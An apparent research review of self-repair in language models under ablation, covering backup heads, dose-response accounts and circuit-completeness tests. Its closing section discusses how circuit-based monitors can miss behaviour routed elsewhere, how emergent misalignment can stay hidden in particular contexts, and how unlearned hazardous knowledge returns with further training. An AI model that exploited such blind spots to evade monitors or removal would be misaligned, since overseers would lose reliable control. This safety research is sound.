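The list of primaries does not have to be complete. Supplying one of the three name movers gave an AUC of 0.94, and supplying two gave 0.97. Including unrelated heads did more harm than leaving out name movers. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. When the components write to the output themselves, researchers can also avoid the problem with single ablations by picking the primaries by their direct effects in the intact model, as Wang and colleagues did.

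### Ablating the name movers and backups together

Joint ablation confirms that the two groups of heads cover for each other:

| Heads ablated | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, while random sets of the same size show no such excess. Ablating the backups together has an effect of 0.30 in the intact model and 1.02 once the name movers have been ablated (1.30 for both groups minus 0.28 for the name movers alone).

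In Gong and colleagues' study, ablating the name movers alone lowers the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 5%. Gong and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero and used a single sentence template, while Wang and colleagues substituted average outputs and used 15 templates. The prompts matter even before any ablation, since the intact model's logit difference is 2.57 in Gong and colleagues' study and 3.56 in Wang and colleagues'. The two drops are closer in logits, at 0.28 and about 0.18. Gong and colleagues measured a drop of 0.23 in another experiment that zeroes the same heads. Neither study separates the effect of the replacement value from that of the prompts.

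Removing the known backup heads along with the primary ones weakens the behaviour but leaves a surprising amount of it intact. With all eleven heads ablated, the logit difference is still about 1.27, half its original value, and the model ranks the right name above the wrong one on 71% of prompts.

Other heads clearly respond too. Ablating the name movers raises the backups' combined direct contribution by 1.11 logits, from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the remaining 133 heads rises slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. Part of this second rise probably comes from the two negative name movers opposing the answer less. But the total becomes positive, so on balance the heads outside the original list now support the right name.

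Gong and colleagues also ablated the name movers while holding selected heads at their normal outputs, so those heads could not respond. Holding the eight known backups caused a further loss of 0.57 logits, and holding the top eight heads from the new ranking caused a further loss of 0.90. This suggests that the ranking includes heads that matter to the repair but are missing from the original list. But the size of the loss can't identify backups by itself. Holding eight heads chosen by a gradient method caused a further loss of 1.36, and none of them was a known backup.

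### Backups of backups

The obvious next step is to add the backups to the primary set and search again. Gong and colleagues explain how to do this with less computation by reusing the measurements from the intact model, but they don't report a second search.

Repeating the search may still miss backups. Suppose again that any one of P1, P2 and B can produce the answer, and that a researcher knows only about P1. After P1 is ablated, ablating either P2 or B alone changes nothing because the other can still produce the answer. Both candidates score zero, so the search stops after one round even though P1 has two backups. The argument that a second ablation must expose a compensating component holds only if nothing else can compensate for that component. Testing pairs of candidates would solve this case, but a third backup would require testing triples, and so on.

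Removing more heads also makes the results harder to interpret. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with the top eight heads in their ranking, the model preferred the right name on 78% of prompts. When they removed the heads ranked ninth to sixteenth instead of the top eight, still along with the name movers, this fell to 55%. But the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, showed that the model's predictions on unrelated text then changed about six times as much. The larger drop on the name task may therefore reflect general damage to the model.

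### What the remaining 0.24 means

A circuit that includes the right backups should respond to the loss of the name movers as the full model does. To test this, Gong and colleagues compare two drops. In the notation used for the original circuit, their incompleteness score is:

D(C) = |[F(M) − F(M \ S)] − [F(C) − F(C \ S)]|

The circuit without backups scored 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from the ranking lowered the score to 0.24, closing about half of the gap, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

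The remaining 0.24 means that removing the name movers still costs the circuit 0.24 logits more or less than it costs the model. That is large compared with the model's own loss, which was 0.28 when the researchers zeroed the heads. (The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the completeness test uses mean ablation.)

A D of zero would not show that the circuit is complete, because D covers only the removal of S, not of every subset of the circuit. D also compares drops in score rather than the scores themselves, so a circuit whose score was off by the same amount before and after the removal would still get a zero.

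A low score doesn't show that the added heads are the right ones. The documented circuit, with the original backups, scores 0.30, worse than the new selection. Choosing heads by their effect after the ablation, without the subtraction, lowers the score to 0.18, even though only one of those eight heads is a known backup.

Gong and colleagues answered this with a second test, in which they ablated each selection of heads along with the name movers and compared the result with ablating the known backups. Their selection came closer than the one that scored 0.18, but the match was loose. The results differed by an average of 0.99 logits per prompt, compared with 1.24 for random heads.

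### Other tasks and models

No comparable list of known backups exists for other circuits, so Gong and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to repair. In GPT-2 small, they ablated a primary set, held one other head at its normal output, and recorded the further loss. They tested 12 combinations of prompt type and primary set, covering name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads. Heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to repair in 11 of the 12 combinations, but the relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

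They also tested eight other models on repeating a random sequence, ablating four induction heads and ten heads from the ranking in each. In all eight, this did more damage than ablating the induction heads with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7 across model families. But heads chosen by a gradient method that used only the intact model gave a factor of 6.9. Measuring each head a second time, which gave a large advantage in finding the name task's backups, gave no clear advantage over the gradient method here.

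### Searching again after removing a circuit

Researchers can also look for a backup by removing a whole circuit and repeating the original search on what is left. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using a task that depends on whether a person or a thing should come next. For example, "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", and "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the".

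They studied GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They ran each model on the second kind of sentence, restored selected connections to their values from the first kind, and measured how much of the difference in the output this recovered. The smallest circuits that recovered at least 85% of the difference contained between 1.7% and 13% of the connections.

After deleting these circuits, the researchers searched again. The best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. Deleting only the 20 highest-ranked connections had nearly the same result, with no new circuit restoring more than 5.6%. Those 20 connections are unusually important, since ablating them left less than 6% of the difference in every model, while ablating any other set of 20 the researchers tried left at least 58%.

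This is strong evidence that the model needs these connections for the task, at least on these prompts, but weaker evidence that the model has no redundancy. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the verb, and one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP. If deleting that connection keeps most information about the verb from reaching later layers, those layers could contain several interchangeable mechanisms and the search would still find none.

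Punzo and colleagues accept that their search does not rule out distributed redundancy. A backup might appear with different data, with a different measure of success, or in a larger and more diffuse set of connections. They also excluded sentences that the intact model handled incorrectly, so their result does not cover those.

### Comparing damage in the circuit and in the model

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) takes a different approach to finding missing backups. Its method splits each of a model's weight matrices into simple pieces and a catch-all component that holds the rest of the matrix. A small number of the pieces must reproduce the model's output on a chosen kind of text. Because the method favours explanations with few active pieces, it could keep one of two redundant mechanisms and leave the other in the catch-all.

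Researchers can check whether a circuit is missing a backup by ablating one of its components, first in the circuit alone and then in the full model. If the ablation does more damage in the circuit than in the full model, the full model probably contains a substitute that the circuit lacks. This amounts to the completeness test of Wang and colleagues, but ablates only one member of the circuit at a time.

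Vigouroux and Sharkey trust the comparison only when ablating a piece does almost no damage in the full model but clear damage in the circuit. Only a small fraction of pieces meet both conditions. The test can therefore detect near-total compensation, but not the partial repair that Rushing and Nanda found to be typical on ordinary text.

They first tried the test on a toy model that copies a number using two attention layers. During training, they randomly switched off one layer or the other, which forced each to learn the task. As expected, the test found many components with hidden backups.

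The results for language models were mixed. In a 12-layer model, the circuit for completing "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" appeared to be complete. Ablating the pieces specific to those two phrases suppressed both completions with almost no effect on other text. In a 4-layer model, the researchers extracted 1,638 pieces for predicting CSS, the language for styling web pages, but found preliminary evidence that the catch-all still contained redundant mechanisms. Two memorised phrases are a much narrower target than CSS, so success on them may not carry over to broader abilities.

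### A circuit that grows from 79 heads to 189

Researchers can also add components until a circuit performs well alone. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how Qwen3-4B learns arbitrary labels from examples in its prompt. The prompt might contain a dozen sentences, each followed by "foo" if it is pleasant or "bar" if it is unpleasant, and then a new sentence for the model to label. The researchers kept a list of named heads active at the last position and replaced the output of every other head there.

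The list began with 67 heads and grew to 79 after further screening. Gao and Gao say these 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right label. Their resample ablation figures work out to 59% for rare-word labels and 49% for labels such as "foo" and "bar".

They then studied prompts whose labels had a relevant meaning, such as "animal" and "food", and found another 110 heads that mattered. The final list has 189 heads, about a sixth of the model's total. With these heads alone, the model favored the right arbitrary label more strongly than when intact. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

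The larger circuit is a worse match by the sufficiency test of Wang and colleagues. The 79-head circuit scored 0.28 below the intact model for labels like "foo" and 0.47 below it for rare words, while the 189-head circuit scored 0.89 and 1.26 above it. These are differences in log-probability, on the same scale as logit differences. The heads left out of the larger circuit lower the answer's score on balance, so a circuit without them scores too high, as the 26-head circuit for the name task did once its negative name movers were removed.

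The list grew because Gao and Gao added heads that mattered on some set of prompts, not because new backups kept appearing. They did not remove the circuit to see what took over. Their results do show why joint ablation is useful even without backups. Among the heads that read the labels, ablating any one lowers performance by at most 0.09, but ablating twenty together lowers it by 0.74. Ablating twenty random heads makes almost no difference. Many small contributions could add up to the 0.74 drop without any head compensating for another.

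Adding enough components can make any circuit pass, but each addition makes the circuit a less specific explanation of the behaviour. Gao and Gao have not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, so it is unclear how many of the 189 heads the circuit needs.

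## Whether backups switch on after an ablation or were already acting

Gong and colleagues look for heads that matter more after the name movers are ablated. A head can come to matter more in two ways. It may be inactive until the name movers stop writing, then start to write the name itself. Or it may respond to the name movers on every run, writing less of the name when they write more, so that its contribution rises when theirs is removed. In the second case, the ablation reveals an existing response rather than switching on a backup.

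Comparing an intact run with an ablated run cannot show whether backups switch on after the ablation or were already acting, because two points fit both a sudden step and a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues therefore weaken an upstream signal gradually, and they argue that later components respond linearly.

### A scale for replacement values

Their method needs pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one that differ only in the fact asserted. Suppose a neuron has activation a on the prompt under test and a′ on its partner. Write m for the midpoint of the two and Δ for a′ − a. Replacing the neuron's activation with a value v then gives it a dose:

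λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose measures how much of the difference between the two prompts the neuron still carries. At +1 it has its normal value, at 0 it has the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the prompts, and at −1 it has the value from the partner prompt. If the activations are 5 and 1, then m = 3, and Δ is −4 for the first prompt and +4 for its partner:

| Replacement | Dose on the prompt with activation 5 | Dose on the prompt with activation 1 |
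|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Midpoint (3) | 0 | 0 |
| The other prompt's activation | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Zero ablation inserts the opposite signal at one and a half times its normal strength on the first prompt and makes the correct signal stronger than usual on the partner prompt, so it doesn't remove the signal on either one.

### How a later unit responds

Ahmad and colleagues then measure what a later unit contributes at each dose. A unit is a single neuron or a single direction in the output of a head or MLP. They set the upstream neuron to the chosen dose, overwrite the later unit with the value it takes on the partner prompt at the same dose, and record how far the margin for the right answer falls. That fall is the unit's contribution, E. It is negative if the unit was working against the right answer. They propose that

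E(λ) = own + γλ

The first term is what the unit contributes at dose 0, using information that reaches it by other routes. The slope γ measures how strongly its contribution follows the upstream signal. A unit is a counterweight if its slope is negative, because it opposes the signal, and a relay if its slope is positive, because it passes the signal on and contributes less as the signal weakens.

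For one neuron in Llama-3-8B, on true statements, own is −0.011 and γ is −0.032. The law gives a contribution of −0.043 in the intact model, −0.011 at dose 0 and +0.021 at dose −1. An experimenter who compared only the first and last figures would see the neuron change from opposing the right answer to supporting it. On the dose account, nothing has switched on, because the same coefficient applies throughout.

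### The tests on true and false statements

The main experiment covers one task, judging whether a statement is true or false, in a Llama, a Gemma, a Qwen and a Mistral model. In each model, one or two neurons account for much of the verdict. Setting them to dose −1 cut the total margin for the right answer by 53% to 57%.

Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units using only the weights, looking for ones that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Of the 81 that the upstream neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. They count these as following the law, although a non-zero slope is little evidence that the response is straight. Of the 68, 52 are counterweights and 16 are relays.

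The evidence on the shape of the response comes from a second step, which fitted each line at doses +1, 0 and −1, then measured the units at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 91% of the variation at the new doses in Llama, 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral. Each line needed separate values of own for true and false statements. With a single value, the lines predicted Mistral's responses less accurately than each unit's average did. Responses level off beyond −1, so this evidence doesn't support the law at −1.5, the dose that zero ablation produced in the example.

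A line is a good approximation within that range, but other smooth curves fit better. Joining the neighbouring measured points cut the squared error at the new doses to about a quarter of the line's, and a quadratic curve cut it to less than a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues report this and claim only that the line captures the main trend. They also note that adding a quadratic term barely changes the slopes. This is weak evidence that the relationship is close to linear, because their doses are symmetrical about zero, so even a large symmetrical bend would barely change the slope.

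Slopes also tended to be larger in units whose input weights lined up better with what the upstream neuron writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This supports the idea of a standing connection, but it doesn't rule out a component that switches on at a threshold, which would also need weights to detect the missing signal.

### The name task's own backups

Ahmad and colleagues applied their test to GPT-2 small, the model whose heads started the debate. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the upstream signal and 300 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. Ten of the heads they examined are in later layers. Nine of these belong to the published circuit, and the tenth, 11.6, is not on Wang and colleagues' list. Seven of the ten follow the law, meaning here that they have a reliable slope and no dominant bend, and all seven are counterweights.

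Head 10.7, the copy suppression head, has the steepest slope at −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. The clearest result is therefore for a head that researchers already knew was active in the intact model.

The response of head 11.10, the second negative name mover, first fell and then rose as the dose changed. When the researchers dosed head 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response became nearly a straight line. Head 11.10 seems to receive much of the name movers' signal through 10.7, so a bent response doesn't necessarily mean the component itself has a threshold.

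The count of seven depends on how the analysis is done. With a different reference for the measurements, all ten heads pass. If the fit leaves out the intact run, two of the later heads no longer pass, but a head in layer 8 does, even though it cannot respond to the name movers.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ran a separate check on 1,000 sentences. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, first in the intact model and then with all three name movers replaced as well. The table shows their results for seven of the eight published backups next to the slopes. A positive effect means the head pushes the model toward the right answer.

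| Backup head | Effect before and after replacing the name movers (Vaidvanathan and colleagues) | Slope γ (Ahmad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.36, then +0.24 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | +0.05, then +0.31 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | Rises by 0.10 | −0.012 (may be zero) |
| 11.9 | Rises by 0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Changes by at most 0.02 | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | Changes by at most 0.02 | −0.004 (may be zero) |
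| 9.0 | Changes by at most 0.02 | Cannot respond |

Both studies find that heads 11.2 and 10.2 respond most and 10.1 hardly responds. Head 11.2 fits the dose account well, since it works against the right answer in the intact model. Head 10.2 has almost no effect until the name movers are ablated, so it could be a reserve or a head whose inputs happen to cancel.

Head 9.0 and the eighth backup, 9.7, cannot have switched on in response to the ablation. Two of the name movers are in the same layer as these heads, and the third is in the next layer. Heads in a layer work in parallel, so 9.0 and 9.7 produce exactly the same output whether or not the name movers are present. If their output has more effect after the ablation, the cause must be in later layers or in the final normalisation.

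Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 change surprisingly little, given that they are three of the four backups that most resemble name movers. This may be because Wang and colleagues measured direct effects, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues let later heads respond. If 10.10 writes more of the name and a later head then suppresses more of it, the total effect of 10.10 could stay the same.

### Why zero, mean and resample ablation disagree

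If a unit follows the law, its change from the intact run is proportional to the distance between the dose and +1. On the prompt with activation 5, the midpoint is 1 away and zero is 2.5 away, so zero ablation should produce 2.5 times as much apparent repair as the midpoint, assuming the line continues that far. On the partner prompt, zero ablation raises the dose to +1.5, so a counterweight would oppose the answer more than usual and the apparent repair would be negative.

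Mean ablation gives smaller doses on average, but their size varies from pair to pair. The dataset mean seldom matches the midpoint between a pair's two activations, and the mismatch produces a large dose when those activations are close together. In the true-or-false task, some doses reached a magnitude of 5.1. On the name task, mean ablation gave head 9.6 a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

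The effect of resample ablation depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. In a set of paired statements, a replacement from a prompt with the same answer gives a dose near +1 and removes almost nothing, while one from a prompt with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1 and reverses the signal. The average dose is close to 0, although hardly any run has a dose of 0.

These differences explain conflicting results on individual prompts better than they explain conflicting averages. If a dataset contains both members of every pair, the doses from any fixed value cancel, like the −1.5 and +1.5 in the first table. An appendix by Ahmad and colleagues shows that a linear response then has the same average for every fixed replacement. Zero and mean ablation can therefore disagree on average only if the data are unbalanced or the response is nonlinear, and nonlinearity is more likely with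 large doses. The neurons that Yavuz zeroed in the capital-city study are an extreme case of large doses. If such a neuron has activations 0.12 apart around a midpoint of 2.5, zeroing it gives a dose with a magnitude of about 42.

Li and Janson (2024) had earlier proposed optimizing the replacement value in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They separate two kinds of damage from ablation. It deletes information that the model needed, and the replacement can also mislead later components, which they call spoofing. Spoofing happens when the replacement makes one prompt look like another or creates a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce it, they replace a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible, on average over the task, to those of the intact model. They find this constant by gradient descent, usually starting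 from the mean.

The optimal constant does no more damage than any other replacement that ignores the prompt. A random replacement, such as a resampled one, does the average damage of the constants it could take, and none of those does less damage than the optimal constant. Since none of these replacements carries information about the prompt, any extra damage from the others must come from spoofing.

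The extra damage is large. For the median head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the name task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. The choice of ablation method also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method with replacing the component's output with its output on a matched sentence containing other names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

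The choice of ablation method also affects evaluations of whole circuits. An automated search found circuits for the name task that did 84% to 85% less damage than the hand-built circuit of the same size under the other ablation methods, but only 29% less under optimal ablation. Much of the hand-built circuit's apparent weakness may have come from misleading values in the components left out of it.

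Self-repair still affects the measurement under optimal ablation, because searching for the least harmful constant also favours constants that the rest of the model can compensate for well. A component with a perfect backup could score zero even if it writes the answer on every normal run. That score correctly shows that the model can do the task without the component, but it is misleading as a measure of what the component does.

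### Dropout and opposition between adjacent layers

Whether self-repair is a reserve also depends on why training would produce it. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, because it disables random parts of a network during training, which favors keeping spares. But dropout is not necessary, since the Chinchilla-style and Pythia models show self-repair without it. It is harder to say whether dropout adds to self-repair unless the same model is trained both with and without it.

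Patrawala and colleagues found opposition between adjacent layers in five of seven model families, which points, if anything, the other way. The exceptions are GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. The researchers note that Phi-3, like GPT-2, has dropout after its attention and MLP blocks, and suggest that this may explain why the opposition is absent. One possible reason is that relying on the next layer for correction helps less if training sometimes deletes the correction. But only two families lack the pattern, so many other differences could explain its absence.

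Models learn this opposition from ordinary text, before any fine-tuning. In OLMo 7B, it appeared between 5% and 21% of the way through training. That training did not involve ablating layers, so the opposition presumably does something useful in the intact model. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this directly.

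The opposition is also selective, as a layer can cancel one part of its predecessor's output and amplify another. The researchers approximated the layer as linear and examined its response along separate directions. Many of the fifty directions where the earlier output was strongest fell into two groups. Along some, the next layer cancelled nearly all of that output, and along others it added about half as much again.

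When Patrawala and colleagues removed the earlier layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often began to write partly in the missing direction. This result lay at one end of a nearly linear response to gradual scaling, though on its own it would look like a backup switching on. They caution that removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state that doesn't normally occur, and that a separate repair mechanism might account for the reversal.

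Standing opposition is therefore a plausible source of self-repair in many current models. GPT-2 small lacks the pattern, so the case for the dose account there depends on evidence from particular heads, especially 10.7.

### A line or a threshold

The two accounts make different predictions between the intact run and the ablated one. Take a unit with own = 0.3 and γ = −0.3, and compare it with one that switches on once more than half of the upstream signal has gone:

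| Dose | Contribution if it responds all along | Contribution if it switches on |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Both units contribute nothing in the intact run and 0.30 at dose 0, so a co-ablation test would flag both. The first unit looks idle in the intact model only because two influences on it cancel. An experimenter has to measure partial removal to tell the units apart.

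Ahmad and colleagues measured at a dose of +0.5, and their results favour a straight line. But they fitted averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements per model. If a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each prompt, and those doses were spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average would also rise in a straight line. A result from Vaidvanathan and colleagues has the same problem. They gradually moved six heads of GPT-2 small from their normal outputs to replacement ones and found that each head's interaction with the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the shift, but this was also an average.

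A stronger test would plot the response on single prompts. Patrawala and colleagues show nearly straight curves of this kind for five randomly chosen tokens. However, the curves track whether one layer's output points against another's, not how much either layer contributes to the right answer.

The test also needs to cover more tasks and to use components chosen because they take part in repair. A unit that promotes the word "true" is a sensible candidate when the task is to give a verdict, but a dormant backup's weights might not reveal its role in this way. Ahmad and colleagues say that a component would be a genuine switch if it barely responded to the signal in the intact model and became active only under ablation, and they do not rule out that such components exist.

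Even a perfectly linear response would not rule out that a component is a backup. Gong and colleagues constructed a model to show how hard a backup can be to detect. In it, the backup contributes (1 − q) × w, where q is the strength of the primary set. As q falls from 1 to 0, this contribution rises linearly from 0 to w, at which point the backup has completely replaced the primary set. The mechanism that suppresses the backup operates on every run, but the backup supports the answer only as the primary set weakens.

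Similarly, a unit can be a counterweight and still support the right answer. One unit in the Mistral model has own = +0.302 and γ = −0.083. Its negative slope means it opposes the upstream signal, but on balance it supports the right answer by about 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 at dose 0, when the signal is gone. The negative slopes of all seven heads on the name task therefore don't show that all seven were working against the right name.

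### What depends on the answer

A researcher who infers what a component is for only from what it does after an ablation will confuse dormant backups with heads that were already acting. Head 10.7 helps after the name movers are ablated, but calling it a backup on that basis would misdescribe it, since on ordinary runs it lowers the score of the right name. Ablating such a head in the intact model should improve the answer, whereas ablating a dormant backup should have no effect.

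Someone who wants to know whether the behaviour survives an ablation has much less need to know whether the backups switched on afterwards or were already acting, because the ablated model's output is the same in both cases.

The dose account does limit what can preserve a behaviour after an ablation. At dose 0, the term γλ disappears, so a unit can support the right answer only with information that reaches it by other routes. The four counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues examine most closely, one per model, all have negative values of *own*. With the upstream signal gone, they still push against the right answer, but less strongly, so they can soften the loss but cannot supply the answer.

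## Whether removing a circuit removes a behaviour, and what safety claims may rest on it

Self-repair takes place within a single run of the model, so the logit difference of about 3.4 that Wang and colleagues measured after ablating the three name movers already included whatever the backups and the weaker suppression had restored. Likewise, if a researcher tests the removal claim directly by ablating all of C and the behaviour disappears, it has disappeared despite any compensation by the rest of the model. Repeating the test with the same prompts and replacement values will give the same result.

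A model generates a longer answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so testing an ablation on the first token shows little about the rest of the answer. The researcher has to keep the ablation in place throughout generation and check the whole text.

### Inferring removal from something else

Self-repair makes it unreliable to infer the removal claim from other evidence. A high score for C alone does not guarantee that removing C will reduce performance, as with the two parallel circuits in the first section. Large direct effects do not guarantee a reduction either, as with the name movers.

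Ablating only part of circuit C can mislead in two ways. The behaviour may survive even though the model needs C as a whole, or it may disappear because one ablated component matters while the rest of C is irrelevant.

People can also overgeneralise a sound result to untested inputs or to the same model after further training. An ablation experiment uses a fixed set of prompts, replacement values and weights. The behaviour can return when any of these changes, without making the original result wrong.

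The table shows what each measurement can establish, for the prompts and replacement values used:

| Measurement | Is C sufficient? | Does removing C remove the behaviour? | Does the behaviour depend only on C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | Tested directly | No evidence | A poor score refutes this, but a good one does not confirm it |
| One component of C ablated from the model | No evidence | If the behaviour disappears, ablating all of C will usually remove it too. If it survives, no evidence | No evidence, unless the same ablation in the circuit gives a different result, which refutes it |
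| All of C ablated from the model | No evidence | Tested directly | Survival refutes this, but disappearance does not confirm it |
| Every subset of C ablated from both circuit and model | Tested directly | Tested directly | Tested directly |

The second row includes "usually" because C may contain components that oppose the behaviour, and ablating those as well could restore some of it. The third row relies on the assumption that ablating the entire model would abolish the behaviour.

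Different safety measures depend on different claims. A developer who wants to delete a harmful ability needs only the removal claim, because all of C will always be missing. A developer who monitors C to detect the ability needs something closer to the dependence claim. If the model can produce the behaviour on some inputs by a route that bypasses C, the monitor will miss it there, even if ablating C abolished the behaviour on every test prompt.

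### Four features that made no difference

Self-repair is also a tempting explanation when an attempt to remove an unwanted behaviour fails. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on programming data that included some insecure code. In one version, the insecure examples carried warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The warnings hardly helped, as the model trained with them still wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time on new requests, compared with 83.3% for a model trained without them and 16.7% for the original model.

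To find out why, Enkhbayar studied another small model, Gemma-2-2B, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern. Clamping four features to zero while the model wrote its answers left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with identified features clamped reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss on a standard coding test. Enkhbayar concludes that redundant circuits compensate when the features are clamped during a run, and that only training can remove what the model has learned.

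If this is right, self-repair defeated an attempt to make a model safer. But the study did not test this explanation, and a simpler one is that the four features never caused the behaviour. Enkhbayar chose them because they were more active when the model wrote insecure code. They and 7 of the other 43 candidates passed a statistical filter meant to remove chance findings, but a feature can pass such a filter if it carries information about the behaviour without producing it.

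The study contains some evidence for the simpler explanation, that the model does not use these features to decide what code to write. Doubling the features or multiplying them by five had no significant effect either. A compensating mechanism could also explain this, but it would have to be strong enough to cancel changes in both directions.

The experiment also left out the most prominent feature that passed the filter. Feature 8684, which Enkhbayar links to code execution, was seven to nine times as active in insecure code as in safe code. So even if the features do matter, the experiment ablated only four of them. The behaviour could have survived through the seven unclamped features, without any later component changing what it did.

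Demonstrating compensation would take more steps. An experimenter would first show that the features push the intact model toward insecure code, then find later components that contribute more once the features are clamped. If those components are compensating, holding them at their normal outputs should lower the rate of insecure code. Gong and colleagues did something similar for the name movers.

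The 0% result is hard to interpret because Enkhbayar reports no run with the same additional fine-tuning and no clamping, so the training alone may have produced it. Ordinary training can lower the rate, since the original Llama model fell from 16.7% to 10% after training on secure code. The 88% and 0% results therefore differ in whether the model had extra training, as well as in how the clamp was used.

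### Ablating a concept while the model trains

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It uses ablation during fine-tuning to try to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait from its training data. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares it with several others.

The researcher first finds directions in the residual stream that represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method projects the activations away from those directions, both when the model computes its predictions and when the training signal passes back through the layers. For a single direction u of length 1, the projection replaces a residual stream vector h with

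h′ = h − (h · u)u

If u points along the first coordinate and h is (3, 4), then h′ is (0, 4). Later layers receive nothing along u, so they cannot learn to use it there. Earlier layers get no training signal that would make them write more or less along u. After fine-tuning, the researcher runs the model without the ablation.

A good result therefore supports a different claim from a good result in an ordinary ablation experiment, because the finished model has nothing ablated and can use the concept's directions again. If the trait stays rare, training did not teach the model to use those directions. It also did not teach the trait by another route while they were blocked, though it could have, because the weights were free to change throughout.

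The best-known application is to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as dangerous medical advice, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its inventors tested (24 and 32 billion parameters). The paper also notes that each new model needs its own sparse autoencoder and a person to interpret the features, and that nobody has tested the method across a wide range of model sizes.

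Riché and colleagues tried it in nine set-ups across five model families. Any method that stops a model from learning will also keep it from learning a bad trait, a problem that affects ablation studies too. To avoid this problem, they used training sets that each showed one trait the model should learn and another it should not. One set consisted of reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming generally harmful.

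Concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best alternatives, averaged over the nine set-ups. However, the confidence intervals were wide, and the alternatives included a family of methods that Riché and colleagues invented.

Their study also shows how the usual tests can miss a trait that survives. One of the other methods, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that tells the model to display the unwanted trait. Because the instruction accounts for the bad examples, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt the trait as its default. Models trained this way did well on standard questions, but the trait could reappear when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt told the model to do the opposite. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that several common interventions can hide emergent misalignment in this way,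 so that it appears only in particular contexts.

These interventions show that a behaviour can look absent on a standard set of questions and still be present in the model. They changed the training and did not ablate a circuit, so they are not evidence that an ablated behaviour returns on unusual prompts.

### Knowledge that returns with further training

Unlearning methods change a trained model's weights to remove particular knowledge. Researchers test how thoroughly these methods work by training the altered model a little more. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested withstood this, and that after 200 training steps the models had regained nearly all their performance on a test of hazardous knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that even harmless examples that did not contain the forgotten material could revive it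 if they shared its format.

Defences applied during training can have the same weakness. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes one that suppresses emergent misalignment only until the model receives a small amount of further training without the defence. According to the paper, no known method reliably prevents emergent misalignment without considerable downsides.

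Fast relearning is by itself only weak evidence that a model kept the knowledge, because a capable model can also learn new material quickly. A fair comparison needs a model that never had the knowledge, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) provides. A model that underwent unlearning after training caught up with an ordinary model within 50 steps, while a model trained from the start on strictly filtered data took 350. The unlearning had evidently left something behind that made the knowledge easier to recover.

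*Beyond Data Filtering* proposes keeping the knowledge in chosen parts of the network during training, so that developers can remove it later. A model treated this way also took 350 steps to relearn the knowledge. It was somewhat worse at general knowledge as well, which might by itself slow relearning. In the later stages, it relearned at a similar rate to an equally weak model trained on less strictly filtered data.

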